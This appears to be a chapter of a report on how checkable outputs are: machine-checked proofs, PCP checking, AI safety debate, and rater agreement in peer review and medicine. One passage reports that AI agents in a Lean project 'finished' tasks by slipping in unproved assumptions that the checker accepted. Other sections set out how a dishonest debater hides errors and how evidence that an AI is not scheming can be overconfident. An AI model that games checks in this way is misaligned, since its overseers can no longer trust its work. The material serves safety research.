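The objection is still partly right, because some limits on who can check are choices. One way to find these is to ask which limits would disappear if everyone involved cooperated fully. The psychologist could share the raw data. Anthropic could publish more of its evidence, though some of it would lose its value as a safeguard once public. But even a willing patient can't let anyone else feel their pain. METR's review is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 than about how checkable safety assessments are in principle.

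Domains also differ in how much a producer can do to let more people check an output. A mathematician can supply a formal proof of a theorem, which readers can check by computer without following the argument. If an adviser recommends charging drivers to enter a city, most residents will have to trust someone's judgment about the data and the traffic model, even if the adviser publishes all of it.

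Separate grades for the best-placed checker and the ordinary user are more informative than a single grade, which hides the difference between them. The two grades are nearly the same for a ten-year forecast. They differed widely for the Yang–Mills theorem, where anyone with the file and a large enough computer could confirm the proof, but it took specialists to notice that the first version of the theorem was too weak.

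## Local checks: when an output can be verified piece by piece

A computer can confirm a proof as specialized as the Yang–Mills one because Lean's kernel checks it one small step at a time. Each check is local, meaning that it depends on only a small part of the output.

Checking work piece by piece depends on two claims, and either can be true without the other:

- Someone can cut the output into parts that are each easy to check.
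- If every part passes, the whole output is good.

The answer to a long calculation is right if every step is right, so it can be checked step by step, provided the producer supplies the steps as well as the answer. A witness statement is easy to split into sentences, but it can mislead even if every sentence is true, for example if the witness doesn't mention being drunk at the time.

### Why a formal proof meets both conditions

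Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is a short proof in ordinary words, starting from three accepted facts:

1. Every multiple of 4 is even.
2. 28 is a multiple of 4.
3. 28 is even (from 1 and 2).
4. Adding 1 to an even number gives an odd number.
5. 29 is odd (from 3 and 4).

If line 5 of a proof is derived from lines 3 and 4, a checker can verify it using only those two lines and the rule that joins them, however long the proof is.

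If every line of a proof passes, the last one must be true, as long as the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true lines to a false one. If it were false, the proof would contain a first false line. That line couldn't be an axiom, and every line it relied on would be true, so a rule would have led from true lines to a false one.

Lean does the same on a larger scale. A theorem can rely on the statement of an earlier result without anyone rechecking its proof, so people who have never met can prove different parts of a theorem. The kernel also checks the step that joins the parts. In *The Proof in the Code*, a book on Lean, Hartnett explains that mathematicians can therefore split a problem into chunks, solve it bit by bit and reassemble it with confidence in every piece.

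### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's machine-checked classification of finite simple groups shows how far piece-by-piece checking can scale. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems, which is about 21 lines per declaration.

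These small pieces depend on each other in long chains. An earlier project at Tsinghua University formalized part of the same classification. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), one of the project's theorems rests on a network of 30,298 statements with 186,187 links between them, and the longest chain is 458 levels deep. Working on independent branches at the same time made the project 4.2 times as fast.

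Axiom found mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two of them. One was in a 2004 book by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith that filled a major gap in the classification. A lemma states that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group, SL₂(5), for which one quantity is 1 where the lemma requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

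The most serious mistake was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification needs. Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups from one family always gives groups in the same family, but when the agents applied it to a group called PSL₂(49), they got PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, but it needed a new proof. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the agents completed a proof by a different route, based on an idea Solomon had proposed in 1976.

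Early in the project, the agents often "finished" a task by adding an unproved assumption. 机器之心 compares this to showing that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs, but they weren't the results the project needed, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. In the finished theorem, an unproved assumption would appear in the statement or in the list of axioms used, or it would stop the parts of the proof from fitting together.

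Counting the parts that pass can also be a poor measure of progress. On October 13, the agents produced code all day, but the team completed only one of its planned proof tasks. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, and nobody could easily tell how many were left.

### How errors add up over many steps

Lean's kernel very rarely misjudges a step, but human reviewers and language models often do. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of correct steps and rejects an argument if any step looks wrong. A correct argument with 1,000 steps passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the reviewer rejects it about 63% of the time.

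This assumes the false alarms are independent. If they cluster, perhaps because the reviewer misreads one symbol wherever it appears, the reviewer will flag fewer correct arguments but flag each of those many times.

Now suppose the argument contains one false step and the reviewer misses 5% of false steps. The reviewer will miss this one 5% of the time, whether the argument has ten steps or 1,000. A longer argument therefore makes the check less complete but no less sound. This assumes the reviewer examines every step with the same care and the producer hasn't chosen a mistake the reviewer is likely to miss.

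To wrongly reject only 5% of correct 1,000-step arguments, the reviewer could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 20,000. Having an expert recheck the flagged steps is usually easier, since a correct argument will have only one on average. If the expert clears 99% of the false alarms, the share of correct arguments rejected falls from 63% to about 1%. But if the expert also mistakenly clears 10% of the real errors, a false step goes undetected 14.5% of the time instead of 5%.

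Similar arithmetic gives the chance that an argument is sound before anyone checks it. If the argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, that chance is 37%. If the steps aren't independent, it can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if all the steps depend only on a single assumption that is 99% likely to be true. It falls to 0% if exactly one step is always wrong and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, even though any given step is still 99% likely to be right.

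An unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If each of the 15,000 pages in the classification of finite simple groups had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that the proof had none would be about 3 in 10 million. Yet the classification was true, and mathematicians could repair its proof. Other errors do more damage. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. None of the three came with Lean code.

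### The PCP theorem: reading only a few places

Lean's kernel has to check every line of a proof because an error could be anywhere. If a million-line proof has one bad line, reading 100 random lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which shows that a producer can rewrite a formal proof so that reading a few random parts is enough to catch an error with high probability.

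The theorem covers every claim in NP, such as "this statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines". The checker reads the claim, tosses some coins, and uses them to choose a few bits of the rewritten proof to read. The number of bits stays the same however long the proof is. A correctly rewritten proof of a true claim always passes. If the claim is false, anything the producer writes fails at least half the time. As with Freivalds's test, repeating the check with fresh coins quickly makes the chance of error tiny.

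The rewriting works by spreading any mistake over much of the proof. One method starts with a string of bits, such as 101. For each of the eight possible selections of these bits, including the empty one, the producer records whether the selection contains an odd number of ones. Changing the last bit to 0 changes the entries for all four selections that include it. Any two different strings of the same length give lists that differ in exactly half their entries, so reading one entry at random has an even chance of telling them apart.

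The checker must also test whether the producer wrote a list of this kind. It picks two selections at random and reads the entry for each, plus the entry for the bits that are in exactly one of them. If both selections have an odd number of ones, for example, the third entry must be even. A list that differs from every genuine list in at least 10% of its entries will fail this test at least 10% of the time.

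These lists are far too long for practical use, since a list for 100 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The theorem's full proof combines them with more compact codes to keep the rewritten proof to a manageable length.

The method needs a formal statement because the rewriting starts from a program that checks ordinary proofs. The rewriting turns each operation of the program into a small equation linking a few bits, and then encodes the bits. No such program exists for recommendations on road charges, so the method cannot rewrite them. The producer must also commit to the rewritten proof before seeing the coin tosses.

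A failed PCP check doesn't show which step of the original proof was wrong. Axiom needed to find and repair the mistakes in the classification, so checking every line was more useful.

### Debate: following one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check long arguments in ordinary language in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down:

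1. One debater makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that together imply it.
2. The other debater picks a smaller claim to dispute.
3. The first debater splits that claim in the same way, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

If every split produces ten claims, six rounds reduce an argument with a million steps to a single step, which is all the judge has to decide. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle every question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is much larger.

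Perfect debaters might need impossible amounts of computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with a version of debate in which everyone agrees on a step-by-step procedure in advance. Some steps can be questions for a human. One debater reports the result of every step, and the other repeats the procedure and points out any wrong result. The honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the procedure itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest case, the judge needs only a fixed number of human answers, however long the procedure is.

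That works because the honest debater can repeat every step. In an open-ended debate, the dishonest debater can split the argument so that nobody can find the false part. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two 500-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The debater then splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but has no known fast way to tell which. The range can be halved well over 1,000 times, and an honest debater who guesses would have to pick the right half every time. The dishonest debater doesn't know where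 the factor is either, but can make these claims without knowing.

The judge can't just accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The prover still splits the claim, but the estimator gives a probability for each part instead of naming a false one. The prover then has to pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and spread the probability of a factor over the ranges. The prover can't reliably find a bad estimate without knowing where the factor is.

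The honest side of a debate can provably win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if the probability of its conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. A chain of 100 necessary steps isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37% if the steps are independent. An honest prover with only a fragile argument for a true conclusion may therefore lose, which makes the method less complete. The judge must also get the final small questions right.

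Bowkis, Irving and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe. If the assessment were split into smaller questions, experts would still disagree on some of them, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Splitting would help if the smaller questions were easier than the original one, but they consider it an open question how often that is true. They also think existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

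### Ten sound papers and an unsound conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. Even if reviewers find nothing wrong with any paper, someone who combines their evidence can reach a badly overconfident conclusion.

Suppose a system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each paper on it has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, each reassuring result doubles the odds that the system is safe. After ten such results, the odds are 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is unsafe.

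Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe. Ten reassuring results then leave about a 9% chance that the system is unsafe. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave that chance at about 9%.

Comparing the papers two at a time can miss these dependencies, because a group can be related even when no pair is. Suppose someone tosses two coins and makes three statements: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help in guessing either of the others, but if any two are true, the third must be too.

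Relying on a few key papers would simplify the dependencies, but the conclusion would then depend on who chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI write a few new papers that capture what the larger collection established. Another AI would test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. People could check this smaller set more easily, but the idea still needs testing.

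### Omissions and faults between the parts

Checking every part of an output doesn't show whether something is missing. For example, an answer about giving a painkiller to a patient with failing kidneys may be accurate in every sentence but omit that the patient's blood-pressure tablets make the painkiller more dangerous. A complete list of drug interactions would make this a local check, because the doctor could look up each of the patient's drugs.

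Proving that such a list is complete can be the hardest part. The classification of finite simple groups lists infinite families and 26 exceptions. Mathematicians can study the exceptions one at a time, but according to Axiom, much of the difficulty was in proving that nothing was missing from the list.

Splitting a task into pieces or recombining the results can also introduce errors. Yin used a checker that had passed all 42 of its unit tests, but it still let mistakes through because the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems or gave a final answer that the checker never saw.

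Security is a property of a whole system, and parts that work correctly on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose one part of a program rejects any file name with two dots in a row, because such names can open private folders, and a later part removes spaces from file names. A name containing a dot, a space and another dot passes the check, but removing the space then produces a forbidden name. The programmers could prevent this by requiring that the name be safe when it reaches the disk, but to write that requirement they would have to consider everything the program does to the name.

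An essay or a recommendation can fail in a similar way. Suppose an adviser writes that a road charge will raise $100 million a year, with at least $60 million of this going to buses and at least $60 million to road repairs. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. If the recommendation has 40 claims, a reviewer could compare all 780 pairs and miss the problem. Checking every group of three would take 9,880 comparisons. Even if the claims are consistent, the reviewer still has to judge whether together they justify the charge.

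### Checking bankers' work one criterion at a time

With a rubric, work that has no formal proof can still be checked piece by piece. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI checkers do this. An AI agent attempted 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2,464 criteria in total. Two bankers judged whether each criterion was met, and a senior reviewer settled the final verdicts.

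The researchers then compared four AI checkers with these verdicts and varied how many criteria their own checker, Gandalf, graded in one session. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unmet criteria that the checker found with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right.

| Criteria per session | F1 score | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
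| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Reducing the number of criteria per session from 64 to 16 improved the score slightly, but reducing it from 16 to 4 nearly tripled the cost without improving the score further. The differences in score are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The cost rises because the checker has to open and read the files again in each new session.

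A criterion can be narrow and still require the checker to read a lot. AutoRubric, one of the other checkers, resent the agent's entire record to a language model for every criterion. With one of the more expensive models, a single task cost $189, and the researchers stopped the run.

The checkers did best on criteria they could check in one place. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria about whether a number matched its source, and on 4.9% of those about whether a required section or file was there. All four checkers did much worse when they had to trace a value from one sheet or file to another, with error rates between 14% and 29%. Judging visual presentation was also hard, with error rates between 16% and 25%.

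Across all the criteria, Gandalf was wrong 9.2% of the time, or about ten times on a typical task with 104 criteria. How much this matters depends on how the user combines the verdicts. If the criteria have equal weight, an output that meets 70 of the 104 should score 67%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, it would score 64% on average, because many of them cancel out. But if an output had to pass every criterion and the errors were independent, Gandalf would pass a perfect one less than once in 20,000 attempts.

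Dücker and colleagues used only one output per task, and they didn't test whether the checkers stay as accurate when an agent trains against them. They also took the rubrics as given, so the error rates don't count anything important that a rubric left out.

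## Agreement among raters as evidence of verifiability

Dücker and colleagues found that an AI checker was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria for bankers' work, where "wrong" meant that it differed from the human reviewers' final verdict. Nobody had an answer key showing whether the reviewers were right. Most professional work has none, so researchers ask several competent judges to assess the same output separately and count how often they agree.

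If people can easily tell whether an output is good, those who look carefully should reach the same verdict. High agreement among raters is therefore some evidence that outputs are easy to check, and low agreement some evidence that they aren't. But the agreement rate is only a measurement of verifiability, and it can be badly wrong.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each fails 4 that the other passes. They agree 92% of the time, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. Each rater passes 94 outputs, and two raters who each passed 94% of outputs at random would agree 88.72% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²).

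Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the improvement over chance that the raters achieved, divided by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The figure is low because the raters hardly agree on which outputs are bad. Of the 10 outputs that at least one rater failed, both failed only 2.

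Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the full pool would differ. In the example, with 188 passes and 12 fails, that is 11.3% of the time. The raters differed 8% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.29. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some outputs. It can also weight disagreements by size, for example by counting a gap of four marks 16 times as heavily as a gap of one.

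Accurate raters can still have a low kappa if bad outputs are rare. Suppose each rater fails 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, and they make mistakes independently. If half the outputs are bad, the raters agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are bad, the same raters agree 90% of the time and kappa falls to 0.23. Kappas from different domains are therefore hard to compare unless the share of bad outputs is similar. A study that publishes the full counts is much more useful than one that gives a single figure.

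### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 experiment covered 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. They agreed on 74% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.33.

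*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa is again about a third. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

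The 2021 figures probably overstate slightly how much the committees agreed. They count 118 papers as agreements even though the authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews and neither committee made a decision. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers and kappa is 0.31.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Because most papers were on neither list, the committees still agreed on over 94% of them, though this was only 8% better than chance.

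Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had run the committees about the papers on which the two committees reached different decisions. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

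After adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores reflected views the reviewers shared and half was particular to the reviewer. They call the second half subjective, but their model can't separate taste, such as disliking a topic, from error, such as misreading a proof.

### Professional work and medical answers

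GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time when they compared unlabelled pieces of work. If we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the comparisons, kappa is about 0.42. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts may have recognized some of the AI work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Experts who disliked AI writing could have agreed for that reason alone.

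HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, has a much larger set of judgments. Doctors read a conversation and an AI's response, then decided whether the response met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases. The doctors split on 22.5% of the cases. Almost every case had exactly two doctors, and they judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Together, these figures give a kappa of roughly 0.37.

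Differences in how strict the doctors were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of this was random, because no doctor judged the same case twice.

*VADE* (2026), which describes a system for building tasks for AI agents from professional sources, includes a case much like the worked example. Two reviewers looked for faults in 186 tasks. One flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged 5, including 4 that both flagged.

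| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014: accept or reject a paper | 74% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021: accept or reject a paper | 77% | 0.35 |
| GDPval: which piece of work is better | 71% | about 0.42 |
| HealthBench: does the answer meet the criterion | 77.5% | about 0.37 |
| *VADE*: is the task faulty | 94.1% | 0.40 |

Raw agreement ranges from 71% to 94%, but the kappas are all between 0.33 and 0.42. Ranking these domains by raw agreement would put fault-finding far ahead of the others, mostly because faults were rare.

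### Agreeing and being wrong

Ten astrologers from one school might read the same birth chart and all predict a career in medicine. Their kappa across many charts could be close to 1 because they all apply the same rules. This agreement would show that it is easy to check whether a reading follows the school's rules, but it would provide no evidence that the readings are true.

Language models trained on similar data could agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they make mistakes independently, they agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Yin argues in *Grading the Graders* that a second language model's answer is external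 to the first but not independent of it. That seems too strong as a general rule, since models from different families do catch some of each other's errors, but it is a sensible assumption until someone has measured how many errors the models share.

Raters can also agree because they all use an easy cue. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers by counting references. A producer trained to please raters can exploit such a cue, which may raise agreement while the work gets worse.

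Requiring agreement can also distort which errors people find. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by AI scribes, which write up doctors' conversations with patients. A panel reviewed suspected errors and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of the omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding what a note should have included takes judgment. Omissions may therefore be more common than the confirmed count suggests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because an earlier filter may have let through weaker candidates for some kinds of error than for others.

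### Disagreeing about a question that has an answer

Experts can disagree because the question is hard. In *VADE*, both reviewers flagged 4 tasks as faulty, and only one reviewer flagged another 11. Further checking confirmed faults in 12 of these 15 tasks, so one reviewer or the other had missed the fault in at least 8 of them. In 9 of the 12, the marking scheme required something the question hadn't asked for, which is fairly easy to confirm once someone points it out.

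Diagnosis is similar. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies had a concordance rate of 75.3%, which fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In another study they cite, pathologists who looked at the same atypia slides twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Differences in values or training between people can't explain why one person gives two answers about the same slide. Some of the inconsistency may come from uncertainty about where to draw the line around atypia, but whether a patient goes on to develop cancer is a matter of fact.

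HealthBench provides a more direct test of whether disagreement means that there is no settled answer. A separate group of doctors had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which doctors split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should admit this. They disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out information that someone could have supplied. Labels for these kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

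An imprecise question can cause disagreement too. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) had people and AI checkers judge AI-generated videos, and traced many of their disagreements to unclear thresholds, such as how flat a mattress must be to count as fully deflated. Others were over whether a small glitch should fail the video. Setting thresholds in advance would remove much of the first kind of disagreement, but they might not match what the user cares about.

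### Three AI models rate the same jobs

Economists often use language models to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (April 2026), Yin, Vu and Persico tested this method by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions and rubric. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and the average exposure score ranged from 0.14 with one model to 0.51 with another.

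The choice of model also changed the economic conclusions. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effects on county labour markets, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant.

In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Michelle Yin suggests that the models may disagree because "exposure" has no settled meaning. It could mean that AI can do part of a task, that workers will become more productive, or that jobs will disappear. If so, making the models more accurate wouldn't necessarily make them agree more, but asking them a more precise question might.

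Some later evidence fits this. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked the narrower question of how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning. They split the question into eight dimensions and had three newer models score the tasks. The models' scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. Both the rubric and the models had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

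These correlations also overstate how closely the models agree. A model that gave every task ten more points than another would correlate perfectly with it but never give the same score. Also, 43.9% of the tasks scored zero because they required physical work, and the models agreed on whether a task was physical about 94% of the time. This easy distinction probably accounts for much of the correlation. And since all three raters are language models, they could share a mistaken view of what reinforcement learning can do.

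### Evidence that can tell these cases apart

An agreement rate can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error, or a hard question from one with no answer. Other evidence can:

- **Independent raters.** If astrologers from rival schools read the same charts and their agreement disappears, it came from the school's rules. If people with different training and incentives still agree, shared error is less likely, though still possible.
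- **Planted errors.** Someone adds outputs with known faults and counts how many the raters catch. If two raters catch the same 6 of 20 planted errors, they agree on all 20 but have missed 70%. The result can be too optimistic if natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones.
- **Later outcomes.** Experts may disagree widely about who will govern in 2036, but everyone will be able to look up the answer then.

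Asking the same rater twice shows how much disagreement comes from inconsistency within one person. Showing raters each other's reasons is also useful. If one reviewer points to a broken step in a proof and the other then changes their mind, the disagreement was about a fact.

Cortes and Lawrence tried the third approach by counting the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. But citations measure influence more than correctness, and a weak correlation among accepted papers is partly to be expected because they all had fairly high scores.

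How people use AI is the closest thing to an outcome for job ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) compares ratings with exposure measured from use of Claude. For database architects, measured exposure was 57.9%. An influential earlier index gave 91.1%, while three models using the paper's evidence-based method gave between 61.5% and 76.2%. For financial analysts, neither approach was clearly closer to measured exposure. Current use is an imperfect standard, since people may not yet use AI for everything it can do.

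### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

When raters disagree, even a perfect producer or checker can't score perfectly against their verdicts. If two doctors disagree on a HealthBench case, any verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other. Doctors disagree on 22.5% of cases, so no checker can match individual doctors more than about 89% of the time.

If we assume that each comparison has a right answer, we can also estimate how far rater error hides real differences in quality. Let e be the rater's error rate and g the checker's true accuracy on a two-way choice, with independent mistakes. Then:

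measured accuracy = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e

By the earlier estimate, e is about 18% for GDPval's experts. Scored against one expert's verdicts, a checker that was right 75% of the time would then get 66%, one that was right 90% of the time would get 76%, and a perfect one would get 82%. The 25-point difference in true accuracy between the first checker and the perfect one shrinks to 16 points. A checker that learned to copy the expert's mistakes could score above 82% and appear better than a perfect one.

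This also affects claims that AI graders have reached the human limit. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five points less than experts agreed with each other. But on these assumptions the limit is 82%, so the grader could still improve by 16 points. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's performance as a grader on HealthBench reflects the doctors' disagreement more than the model's limitations. The model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but a better grader could agree with them more often.

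Using the majority verdict of several raters raises the limit only if their mistakes are independent. If they disagree because they want different things, the majority verdict measures which preference is more common.

### Defining "unverifiable" by disagreement

The July 2026 paper *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* makes disagreement part of the definition of verifiability. It starts with how uncertain the target output is before anyone sees the request, and calls the share of this uncertainty that the request removes the task's reliability ceiling. It then divides what remains:

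1 − reliability ceiling = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More information could close the resolvable gap, but nothing could close the subjective gap, because it depends on things like taste and culture that have no single correct value. A task is unverifiable if its subjective gap is greater than zero. The paper's examples include creative writing and open-ended advice.

The paper's proof that no fixed checker can be perfect on such tasks relies on disagreement among evaluators. A checker given only the request and the output must accept the same outputs for everybody, so wherever evaluators differ, its verdict contradicts at least one of theirs.

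One objection is that this confuses disagreement among raters with the absence of a correct answer. Two pathologists may give different verdicts on a slide because one of them is wrong. The definition partly avoids this problem because it classes diagnosis as a task where more information could settle the answer. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the reliability ceiling directly. Anyone who estimates the subjective gap from raters' verdicts will tend to count mistakes as differences of taste.

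Agreement can also make a domain seem more verifiable than it is. In the proof, an output is correct if the evaluator accepts it, so an evaluator can't be mistaken. If a school of astrology has rules that fix one reading for every birth chart, and all its members follow them, both gaps are zero and astrology counts as fully verifiable.

The definition makes more sense for the paper's main purpose, which is to predict how well language models can match the outputs people want from them. Whether astrologers' readings are true doesn't affect the score of a model graded against them, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to act on a reading.

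People can sometimes separate facts from preferences by splitting a question into parts. Two advisers may disagree about a city's road charge because one expects it to cut traffic by 5% and the other by 20%, or because one cares more about drivers' costs and the other about clean air. Traffic counts could help settle the disagreement about traffic, even if the advisers never agree on whether costs or clean air matter more.

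## Six domains compared on every dimension

A formal proof does well on nearly every dimension, and a recommendation on road charges does badly on nearly every one. The four running examples fall between these two and are harder to place.

In the table, a high grade always means easier to check, so a high grade for cost means low cost and a high grade for delay means a short delay. Users can normally ignore any shortfall when the grade is high. A middle grade means the shortfall matters for some uses, and a low grade means the check helps little. For delay, high means a verdict within a day, middle means within a year, and low means longer than a year.

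Soundness and completeness apply to the producer named at the top of each column, and resistance applies to the same producer if it is optimizing for acceptance. Agreement compares separate checkers of the same kind, such as two doctors or two test suites written by different programmers.

| | Formal proof | Software patch | Clinical answer | Research claim | Ten-year forecast | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
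| **Producer** | Mathematician or AI system | AI agent with no training on these tests | AI model with no training on the rubric | Psychologist | Forecaster | Adviser to a city |
| **Checker** | Lean's kernel, with a fixed list of axioms | An open-source project's tests | One doctor with a rubric | Outside team that rechecks the analysis and repeats the experiment once | Anyone who looks up the outcome | Outside team that studies the results after three years |
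| **Soundness** | High: kernel errors are very rare | Middle: some buggy patches pass | Middle: doctors miss some errors | Middle: chance can look like an effect | High: the outcome is on record | Low: nobody sees the city without the charge |
| **Completeness** | High: every complete proof passes | High: working patches pass correct tests | Middle: doctors reject some good answers | Low: a small study misses many real effects | High: the outcome is on record | Low: other events can hide a benefit |
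| **Resistance** | High: every step must follow the rules | Low: a producer can learn what the tests omit | Low: persuasive writing can hide an error | Middle: the author can't control the new data, but the repeat may copy a flawed design | High: forecasters rarely control the outcome | Low: the adviser can influence which results count |
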